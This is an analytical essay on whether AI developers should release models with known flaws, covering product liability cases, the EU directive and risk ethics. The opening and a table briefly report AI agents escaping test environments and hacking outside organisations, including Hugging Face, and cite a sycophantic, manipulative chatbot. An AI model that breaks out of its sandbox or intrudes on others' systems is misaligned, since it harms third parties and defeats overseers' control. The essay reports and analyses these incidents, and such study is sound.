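Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that, according to Anthropic, its safeguards prevent the behaviour that might make a pause necessary. That claim was too confident, given that TechSpot noted a month later that Anthropic had admitted its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

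### What kind of evidence changed a decision?

The table compares what the companies knew before anyone outside was at risk with what later changed their plans.

| Case | Knowledge before exposure | First decision | What changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' unease, good scores | Launch | Two days of public use |
| Mythos Preview | Working attacks on major software | Withhold | Safeguards on a successor |
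| Browser agents | Measured attack success rates | Limited preview | Possibly lower rates |
| Long-running model | Tests that missed the fault | Limited staff use | Incidents during staff use |
| Astra | Tests that could not rule out Critical skills | Slow development | Stronger safeguards |
| September training run | A safety case with a false assumption | Train | An escape to the internet |

The companies responded more to demonstrations than to impressions. A manager can easily overrule a tester who finds a chatbot "slightly off", but nobody can dismiss a model's break-in to a well-protected browser as a matter of taste. The feared harms were also very different, however. OpenAI might have launched the GPT-4o update even if its flattery had been precisely measured, since the company has released browser agents despite precise measurements of a serious weakness. There are too few cases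 to separate the effect of stronger evidence from the effect of greater feared harm.

A tester's warning is easier to dismiss as one person's opinion when the company has no record of how often testers' unease predicts a real problem. The company could build that record by having testers rate every update before launch and later comparing their ratings with users' complaints.

Cost probably mattered as well. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update cheaply because it still had the previous version, and Anthropic could keep selling its Opus models while it withheld Mythos Preview. Stopping the training of the strongest models is much more expensive, and OpenAI did so on a large scale only after a model had broken into another company's systems. These cases also include only what the companies chose or felt obliged to disclose, so they leave out launches that were quietly cancelled and models released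 with known flaws that nobody else noticed.

Only the tests of Mythos Preview and Astra, and to a lesser extent those of the browser agents, led a company to restrict a model before outsiders were at risk. Even a review that finishes before release can come too late. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face was never a customer for it. Models that can act on the internet may put outsiders at risk from the first training run, months before anyone has to decide whether to release them.

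## Does disclosing a flaw reduce a company's legal responsibility?

A company that releases a model with a known flaw may have to defend that decision in court if the flaw hurts someone. In the United States, a clear warning can defeat a claim that the company failed to tell users about a danger, but usually not a claim that it should have built the product differently.

### Design defects and failures to warn

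US product liability is mostly state law and varies by state. Courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under Section 2, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. A product is also defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting them made it not reasonably safe.

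Claimants often bring both claims under two legal theories, negligence and strict liability. To prove negligence, they must show that the company didn't take reasonable care. In strict liability, the court looks at the product instead of the company's conduct, so even a careful company can lose.

Under the American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe when they did so was not defective. The third Restatement rejects that rule. It requires a seller to remove a danger if it reasonably can, because some users will never see the warning and others will be inattentive. The experiments on chatbot notices support this reasoning.

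In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The mechanic still won in the Texas Supreme Court because other manufacturers already used a stronger design for the tyre's inner edge.

The label could still have saved the manufacturer money, since many states reduce compensation by the injured person's share of the fault. If a jury puts the loss at $1 million and that share at 30%, the manufacturer pays $700,000. Terms of use help less, because under Section 18 of the Restatement, a seller of new products can't use a disclaimer to avoid an otherwise valid personal injury claim.

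Identifying the alternative design is often the hard part of a claim about a chatbot. The alternative to the April 2025 GPT-4o update was obvious, because OpenAI restored the previous version within days. Nobody knows how to build a model that never hallucinates, so a claimant would have to propose something narrower, such as making the model look up drug doses before answering. A warning therefore reduces a developer's legal responsibility most when nobody knows how to fix the flaw. Claimants can also find alternatives in competitors' publications. For example, a person whose browser agent emptied a bank account could point out that Anthropic had blocked its own agent from financial sites.

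California, where families have brought most of the chatbot suits, is more favourable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### What does "foreseeable" mean in court?

A company has to foresee the general kind of harm but doesn't have to predict the exact event. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that car makers must design for collisions, even though they don't intend them, because collisions are bound to happen. The same reasoning covers many kinds of misuse. For example, an AI developer can predict that some teenagers will confide in a chatbot about suicide without knowing which ones.

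Courts also consider what a company should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about asbestos, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge and said they had a duty to test their products. The third Restatement likewise treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. A foreseeable limitation can therefore make a developer liable even if nobody at the company measured it.

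In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that strict liability for failure to warn covers only risks that were known or knowable when the company distributed the product. If a quirk as unexpected as GPT-5.1's goblins had hurt someone, OpenAI could have relied on this limit.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has replaced its 1985 product liability rules with Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Older products stay under the previous rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those cover software. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, according to its introduction. It exempts free and open-source software that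 nobody supplies commercially.

Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's introduction, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. An AI developer therefore couldn't rely on a 300-page system card alone to avoid liability.

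The directive treats faults that come to light later more strictly than the 1985 rules did. Under the 1985 rules, a company could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. Under the directive, it loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was under its control. A developer controls a hosted model for as long as the model is on sale. If it releases a model in January, learns in March that the model gives dangerous advice about insulin, and does nothing, it could be liable for a resulting overdose in April.

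A developer can still argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what could have been discovered with the knowledge available while the developer controlled the product, so failing to look for defects doesn't help the developer. If a developer refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

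The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination, so an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has to rely on other laws.

### How have courts treated chatbots so far?

The leading US ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a character from "Game of Thrones" had encouraged him to take his own life. The company's defence rested partly on the argument that software can't be a product because it isn't tangible, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

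On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, she treated the app as a product where the alleged defect arose from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. Flattery is harder to classify because it consists of words but can result from a decision about how to train the model.

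The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no jury ever tested them. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and its co-defendant Google had agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and those of other families. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

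Other courts don't have to follow the Garcia ruling, but Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, places it in a wider trend that began with social media cases, in which judges look at how software works instead of exempting all software from product liability. But in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

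Outside product liability, a warning has already helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge rejected the claim in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the answer. A similar argument failed for Air Canada in 2024. Its chatbot had misinformed a grieving customer about discounted fares, and the airline pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website. A Canadian tribunal saw no reason for the customer to have checked one page against the other, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

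### Raine v. OpenAI and related suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn, each in strict liability and in negligence, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* case summary.

The case is still undecided. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT cases that California courts are handling together before one judge in San Francisco. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen of these suits in July and that the families' lawyers expected at least 50. The judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the families in August. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families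 still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a lawsuit against OpenAI while a related state case went ahead, according to Daily Journal (2026). The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly and failed to warn of its risks. The judge decided only whether the federal suit should wait, so the ruling doesn't indicate who will win.

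The families cite alleged internal warnings as evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger. The Raines allege that the company shortened GPT-4o's safety testing to a week, and that its software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. According to Fortune (2025), claimants in seven more suits from November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

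If the families can prove that such warnings were given, it will be easier to show that the harm was foreseeable. They may also win punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. In California, these require malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. But a general complaint about rushed tests would be weak evidence. The week of testing that staff criticised in the press looked for catastrophic risks, so the families need documents showing that someone warned about the kind of harm their relatives suffered.

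OpenAI answered the Raines in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to OpenAI, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards.

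The argument about causation could defeat the claim completely, since a company isn't liable for a death that its product didn't help to cause. The argument about the terms is weaker because teenagers predictably ignore such rules. OpenAI can present the 100 referrals as a safeguard that worked, but the parents can reply that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and still continued the conversation.

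On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The disclosure was useful, but it came more than four months after Adam Raine's death. The date OpenAI first knew about the problem could matter a great deal at trial.

State governments are using a different kind of legal claim. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for saying without basis that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion. Florida had sued in June, and Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

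Disclosure should help more against a claim of deception, because it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a danger it has described prominently. But few parents read technical incident reports, so an admission in one may not offset a reassuring message in an app store, and the states can quote the admission against the company.

### What did Meta's internal research do in New Mexico?

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act. The verdict concerned social media, not chatbots, although the lawsuit had also made public staff messages about Meta's AI companions. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

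The main question was whether Meta had told the public something different from what it knew. Lee (2026) reports in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* that jurors examined internal correspondence and reports on child safety and heard from executives, engineers and whistleblowers. They worked through a checklist of what Meta had allegedly known but not disclosed, including how much content about teenage suicide was on its platforms and how poorly it enforced its ban on users under 13. Before the trial, the state had cited an internal estimate that about 100,000 children a day were sexually harassed on Facebook and Instagram.

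Meta's lawyers replied that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful material, while acknowledging that some gets through. The jury evidently didn't think these disclosures made up for the company's other statements. Meta said it would appeal and that it was "clear about the challenges" of finding harmful content (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026, *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg’s social media products are harmful for children*).

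In August, after a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He also ordered changes to the platforms, including prominent warnings about risks. PBS reported that Meta plans to appeal that ruling too. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) describes a separate $25 billion judgment against Meta in October. It came from another New Mexico case, which concerned misleading Facebook users about privacy and other matters.

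The New Mexico verdict shows AI developers how a jury may react when a company's research contradicts its public statements, though it isn't a precedent on whether a chatbot's design is defective.

### Does the law discourage companies from looking?

Written findings have hurt companies in court for decades. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests to show that it knew the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. An executive could conclude that not running the tests carries less legal risk.

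Monitoring conversations after release creates a similar problem, because a company can be sued for failing to act on information it would not otherwise have had. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI was negligent because it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the authorities.

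But ignorance has legal costs as well. The table gives a rough comparison under US law.

| What the developer did | Likely position if someone is hurt |
|---|---|
| Found the flaw and fixed it | Strong, with records that show care |
| Found a flaw it couldn't fix and warned clearly | Good on failure to warn, uncertain on design |
| Skipped tests that a careful developer would run | Liable for what the tests would have revealed, but less exposed to punitive damages |
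| Found the flaw and released the model without a fix or a warning | Weak, and exposed to punitive damages |

Testing therefore worsens a developer's legal position mainly if the developer wouldn't act on the result. The danger is that a company under pressure to launch may expect not to act, and may also hope that if it skips the tests, claimants will be unable to prove what those tests would have found.

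Requiring companies to disclose product risks can discourage them from researching those risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built an economic model in which companies choose whether to study their products. Under negligence, companies learn more about the risks if they can keep bad results to themselves. Under strict liability, mandatory disclosure doesn't change how much they learn, because a company pays for the harm whether or not it reveals the risk.

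The clearest evidence that companies limit research to reduce their liability comes from Meta. In September 2025, current and former employees told The Washington Post that company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality, after leaked studies damaged Meta in 2021. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. The next month, a judge in the District of Columbia found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta called these routine legal discussions and said nobody had deleted any findings.

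Hospitals provide evidence in the other direction. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but disclosure evidently didn't lead to a surge in lawsuits. Unlike the hospitals' programme, a system card discloses flaws without offering compensation.

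Nobody has measured either effect among AI developers. OpenAI published detailed accounts of its models' misbehaviour in 2026 while dozens of suits were pending, so litigation hasn't stopped it from disclosing faults, but outsiders can't see which tests a lawyer advised against.

### Required testing, protected reports and whistleblowers

One remedy is to make testing compulsory. A drug company can't avoid learning about side effects by skipping clinical trials, because regulators won't approve a drug without them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. A similar duty to test for sycophancy or wrong medical advice would remove much of the advantage of not knowing about these flaws.

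Another remedy is to keep some findings out of court. Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can send analyses of their errors to patient safety organisations, and patients generally can't use those analyses in lawsuits, though they can still use their medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's analysis of a near miss but leave chat logs and test results available to claimants. If the protection were broader, a company could hide its worst findings by labelling them as safety reports, and a jury like the one in New Mexico might never see them.

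Courts have been reluctant to create such protection themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to shield a cruise line's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies would continue them anyway to prevent accidents and the resulting lawsuits.

In federal court, a claimant generally can't use a fix made after an injury to prove that the product was defective. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases, because it thought a mass producer would not leave a product dangerous and risk many more lawsuits just to prevent a fix from being used as evidence. Families suing in California may therefore be able to cite OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence of what it could have done earlier.

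Under the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, a developer that published a model card and design specifications would be immune from many lawsuits over mistakes by professionals, such as doctors, who used its model. Reckless developers would lose the immunity. The bill would encourage better documentation, but it would also let a company avoid liability for a flaw by disclosing it, even if the company could have fixed it cheaply. A patient harmed because a doctor relied on the model would bear part of the loss without having seen the model card.

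Whistleblower laws make it harder for companies to hide findings. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. A tester worried about sycophancy would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. A federal bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover a wider range of AI workers and dangers. None of these measures helps if the company never ran the test, because the employee has no finding to report.

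## Should a developer release a model with a known serious flaw?

Courts usually get involved only after an injury. Before that, the law leaves developers a lot of room to decide whether a flaw is bad enough to hold a model back. Some people would compare the expected benefits of the release with the expected harm. Others would ask whether the people at risk have agreed, and others would refuse any release whose expected harm exceeds a fixed limit. Developers often argue that they have to release a model to learn how to make it safe, or that a rival will release something similar anyway.

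An invented example makes these positions easier to compare. A company has built an assistant that would answer 5 million health questions a week. In tests, one in 5,000 of its answers is dangerously wrong. It might, for instance, tell a parent to give a feverish toddler an adult dose of a painkiller. The company knows how to fix the flaw, but doing so will take eight weeks.

### Weighing benefit against harm

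In professional risk analysis, the usual rule is to accept a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticises this rule but says its main attraction is that luck averages out over many similar cases. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. If the estimates are right, making seat belts compulsory will save about 100 people a year. This reasoning fits the health assistant well because it gives millions of answers a week, so the number of dangerous ones will be close to what the error rate predicts.

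If the company releases the assistant now and repairs it after eight weeks, the assistant will give 40 million answers in the meantime, 8,000 of them dangerous. That is about 5,000 ordinary answers for each dangerous one, so waiting is better if one dangerous answer does more harm than about 5,000 ordinary answers do good.

Suppose that one dangerous answer in 100 leads to a death. Releasing now would then cause 80 deaths, or one for every 500,000 answers. If an ordinary answer only saves the user ten minutes, 500,000 of them save about nine and a half years of people's time, and waiting looks clearly better. But if one answer in 100,000 leads someone with chest pain to call an ambulance in time, the release prevents 400 deaths and causes 80. The decision depends heavily on how much good the ordinary answers do, which the company can't learn from an error rate.

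The table shows how the result changes with the error rate and the size of the release.

| Release | Error rate | Answers in eight weeks | Dangerous answers | Ordinary answers per dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.02% | 40 million | 8,000 | About 5,000 |
| All users | 0.2% | 40 million | 80,000 | About 500 |
| 5% of users | 0.02% | 2 million | 400 | About 5,000 |
| 5% of users | 0.2% | 2 million | 4,000 | About 500 |

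Releasing the assistant to 5% of users doesn't make it safer for those users, so the ratio stays the same, but it does limit the harm if the company has underestimated the error rate. If the true rate is ten times the estimate, a full release produces 72,000 more dangerous answers than the company expected, and the small release produces 3,600 more.

Without the assistant, people would search the web, phone a nurse, use another chatbot or do nothing during the eight weeks. The calculation so far assumes that they would get no health advice, but the company should count only the difference that its assistant makes. If the alternatives would dangerously mislead people 0.01% of the time, the release adds 4,000 dangerous answers, not 8,000. If they would do so 0.03% of the time, the release prevents 4,000.

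A company that subtracts the harm people would suffer without the release also has to subtract the benefits they would get without it. Otherwise, the release looks better than it is. If people could get half of the value elsewhere, the release adds the equivalent of only 20 million ordinary answers. With 4,000 additional dangerous answers, the ratio is again 5,000 ordinary answers to each dangerous one.

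Hansson objects that adding up benefits and harms ignores who they happen to. He describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only person who can repair it has a 90% chance of dying if he tries. Letting the gas out instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, or about ten expected deaths. A manager who only minimises expected deaths has to send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to make one person bear almost the whole risk.

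Averaging also fails for very rare, very large disasters. Good luck in other decisions would not offset a nuclear war. The calculation is therefore more useful for weighing the harm from wrong medical answers than the catastrophic risks covered in developers' safety frameworks.

### Who bears the harm, and can anyone undo it?

Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) proposes a method for finding such unfairness. The analyst sorts the people concerned by whether they face the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. In the example, the company makes the decision and earns the money but faces almost none of the medical risk. Users both face the risk and benefit from it. A toddler whose parent asks about a painkiller faces the risk but has no say in the release or in what the parent asks.

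An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose 2% of the questions are in Swahili and half of the dangerous answers are to those questions. One Swahili answer in 200 is then dangerous, compared with one in 9,800 in other languages. A company might reasonably release the assistant at the lower rate but not at the higher one. It could switch off Swahili until the fix is ready, which would halve the number of dangerous answers but leave Swahili speakers without a service that everyone else has.

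The calculation also counts all dangerous answers equally, although some harm is reversible. A patient may never recover from liver failure after an overdose, unlike the effects of skipping a vitamin for a week. Withdrawing the assistant would not help people who have already followed its advice. A release with quick detection and compensation is much easier to defend if most of the 8,000 dangerous answers would cause temporary illness rather than permanent injury.

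### Did the people at risk agree?

In medical research, doctors normally need a person's informed consent before trying an unproven treatment, but technology companies rarely face such a requirement. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) contrasts a new cancer drug, which would need about a decade of trials, with the iPhone, which Apple could simply put on sale despite its uncertain effects on society.

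Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that introducing a new technology is a kind of experiment on society, because some effects appear only once people use it. Martin and Schinzinger, who wrote earlier on engineering ethics, had concluded that such experiments also need informed consent. Requiring consent is appealing because a person who understands and accepts a risk is not just being used for other people's benefit.

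Van de Poel thinks the requirement can't work for most technology. A company often can't identify everyone its product might affect. Even if it could, each of those people would have a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. And when a technology is new, the information a reasonable person would need before agreeing may not exist yet.

In the health example, the company has some of that information and can tell users that one answer in 5,000 is dangerously wrong. But users can't tell which answer that is, and someone who knew enough to spot it probably wouldn't have needed to ask. Experiments on chatbot notices suggest that many users would follow the wrong advice despite a warning. The toddler can't consent at all, and the parent's agreement means little if the parent can't judge the dose.

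Consent works better for some users than for others. A pharmacist who agrees to test the assistant can recognize a dangerous dose and correct it before anyone takes it. The company could therefore release the assistant to pharmacists and doctors first, although their patients would still depend on them to catch the errors.

Researchers who run studies on social problems face a similar difficulty because they often can't ask everyone in an online community for consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) lists several alternatives, including group consent, public notices and a waiver from an independent ethics committee. Van de Poel also replaces individual consent with weaker conditions. The company must inform people about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body must approve it, and people must be able to influence how it runs and withdraw from it.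 Because a majority might still sacrifice a minority, he adds protection for vulnerable people and a fair distribution of risks and benefits.

A parliament could approve rules for a whole class of products, such as medical assistants, and leave a regulator to apply them, since it couldn't vote on every model update. A company's own reviewers can't give this kind of approval because their employer profits from the release.

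Hansson (2004) starts from a right instead of a procedure. In his view, each person has a right not to face risks that other people impose, but the right has exceptions, since otherwise nobody could drive a car. He builds up the exceptions in steps:

1. A risk is acceptable if the person who faces it gains more from it than she loses. This is too strict, because a stranger's driving endangers her without helping her.
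2. A risk is also acceptable if people exchange it. She lets others drive, and they let her drive.
3. People can exchange different risks. She lives near a factory that makes things for others, and they live near one that makes things for her.
4. The whole arrangement also has to be fair, so that one class of people doesn't do all the dangerous work for a tiny share of the benefit.

Under the resulting rule, the company may expose a patient to the assistant's errors only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the patient's advantage. Free access, compensation for injuries and similar error rates across languages would all help it meet that standard. The rule's weakness is the word "fair", which two reasonable people could apply to the same assistant with opposite results. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it needs more detail. Still, a favourable total is no longer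 enough under this rule, and the company needs a reason it could give to a patient who faces the risk.

### Is there a limit that no benefit can justify crossing?

A company could avoid many of these arguments by setting a maximum level of harm and refusing to release any model that exceeds it. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits on the risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He presents these as levels people accept, which doesn't prove that people should accept them.

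If one dangerous answer in 100 leads to a death, as assumed earlier, one answer in 500,000 is deadly. This risk is within a limit of one in 100,000 but above a limit of one in a million. However, someone who asks one question a week for a year faces a risk of about one in 9,600, which is above both limits. A company could therefore meet its own limit by measuring risk per answer instead of per user.

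The philosopher Robert Nozick identified a deeper problem with permitting risks below some limit. People who believe in strong individual rights think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Since they set no minimum amount for theft, they have no obvious basis for saying that a small enough chance of killing someone doesn't violate rights. Any numerical limit has to rest on something else, such as a judgement about costs and benefits, which the limit was supposed to replace.

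An arbitrary limit can still be useful, as speed limits are. The company can set it months before launch, when nobody has yet promised the product to customers. A product manager can raise a disputed estimate of the benefits until it exceeds the harm, but people would notice a change to a published limit. Limits are also better suited to catastrophes, for which averages are a poor guide. Limits protect people only as long as the company keeps them, and Anthropic gave up its fixed commitment to pause less than three years after making it.

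The main drawback of a limit is that it can block a release that would save lives. If people's other sources of advice are dangerously wrong 0.03% of the time, an assistant that is dangerously wrong 0.02% of the time would reduce deaths, yet a strict limit could keep it off the market. The company could apply the limit only to the risk its assistant adds, but the limit would then weaken whenever the alternatives got worse.

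A company also can't rely on health statistics to show that it has crossed a limit. Hansson writes that, as a rule of thumb, studies of disease in a population can reliably detect only relative increases of about 10% or more. If 10% of people already die of a disease, a product that kills one more person in 100 could go unnoticed. Eighty extra deaths among millions of users would not show up in a large country's figures, so the lack of a visible rise is weak evidence that the company has stayed within the limit.

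### Can a company release a model in order to learn?

Learning from use is central to OpenAI's approach, which it calls iterative deployment. The company, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects AI to improve through a series of increasingly useful systems, so experience with each one should help make the next one safe. It also says that releases give society time to adapt. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2 had been misplaced but had led the company to this strategy, which he called "one of the most important things we've figured out".

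The argument has support outside the industry. Van de Poel describes a dilemma that David Collingridge identified in his work on the control of technology. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people may depend on it so much that it is hard to change. One way to address this is to introduce the technology gradually and watch its effects.

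The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk uses car air bags as an example. Before air bags became common around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The air bags still injured a considerable number of people, though most of the injuries were minor. Engineers then studied real accidents and made such injuries much rarer and less severe.

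But the air bag engineers learned about injuries that their tests had missed. The health company already knows about its assistant's flaw and how to fix it, so it would learn little about that flaw by releasing the assistant. Learning from use is a good reason to accept the possibility of unknown faults, but a much weaker reason to release a model with a serious known one.

Van de Poel's first condition for an acceptable experiment is that the company has no other reasonable way to get the knowledge. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such way. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, deletes the older model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts the faults in the new answers. OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour,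 and compared its predictions with what happened after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of roughly ten. The method can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

The assistant's flaw is 40 times as common as that minimum, so a simulation could measure it. With a typical error, the true rate might be anywhere from 0.013% to 0.03%, which would put the break-even point between about 3,300 and 7,500 ordinary answers. That is precise enough for a company that considers a dangerous answer as bad as 100,000 ordinary answers are good, but not for one that puts the figure at 4,000.

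Williams, Sheahan and colleagues observe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most tests provide little evidence of how often a fault will occur in use. Simulating deployment is an improvement, but it also has gaps. Someone still has to recognise a dangerous medical answer, which may require a doctor. The simulation also can't show whether the user would have followed the advice. And it needs past conversations, which a company has only if it has released something before. OpenAI also tried using a public collection of conversations, and its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

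A small release can fill some of these gaps. Suppose the company opens the assistant to 5% of users and learns enough to finish the fix in six weeks instead of eight. Those users get 1.5 million answers, of which 300 are dangerous. Everyone then gets the repaired assistant two weeks early, which adds 10 million safe answers. This raises the ratio to about 38,000 ordinary answers for each dangerous one, so the case for releasing is more than seven times as strong as before. If the company learns nothing that speeds up the fix, the ratio is 5,000 again.

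Learning from use doesn't require a fast or wide release. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed the company's claim that it had been too cautious with GPT-2. He argued that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment. That seems right, and it is unfair to judge the decision by how harmless GPT-2 turned out to be, because nobody knew that in February 2019.

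### What if a rival will release it anyway?

A developer may accept that its model is too dangerous and still argue that holding it back would achieve nothing, because a competitor is about to release something similar. This is sometimes true. If every user would switch to a rival assistant with the same flaw, waiting would prevent no injuries and would only change which company got the revenue.

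Usually only some users would switch. Suppose 30% of the questions would go to a rival whose assistant has the same error rate. Waiting then prevents 5,600 dangerous answers instead of 8,000, and deprives users of 28 million answers instead of 40 million. Users still lose 5,000 answers for each dangerous one prevented, so a rival with the same flaw makes the decision less important without strengthening the case for release.

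The result depends on how dangerous the rival's product is. At twice the error rate, it would give 4,800 dangerous answers during the eight weeks, so waiting would prevent only 3,200, and the break-even point would rise to 8,750. At half the error rate, the break-even point would fall to about 4,100. A developer that relies on this argument therefore needs evidence that the rival's product is both coming and worse.

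#### The unilateralist's curse

There is also reason to distrust the judgment of the developer who releases first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but each makes a random error in estimating the action's value. A harmful action will therefore happen if even one member overestimates its value enough to take it.

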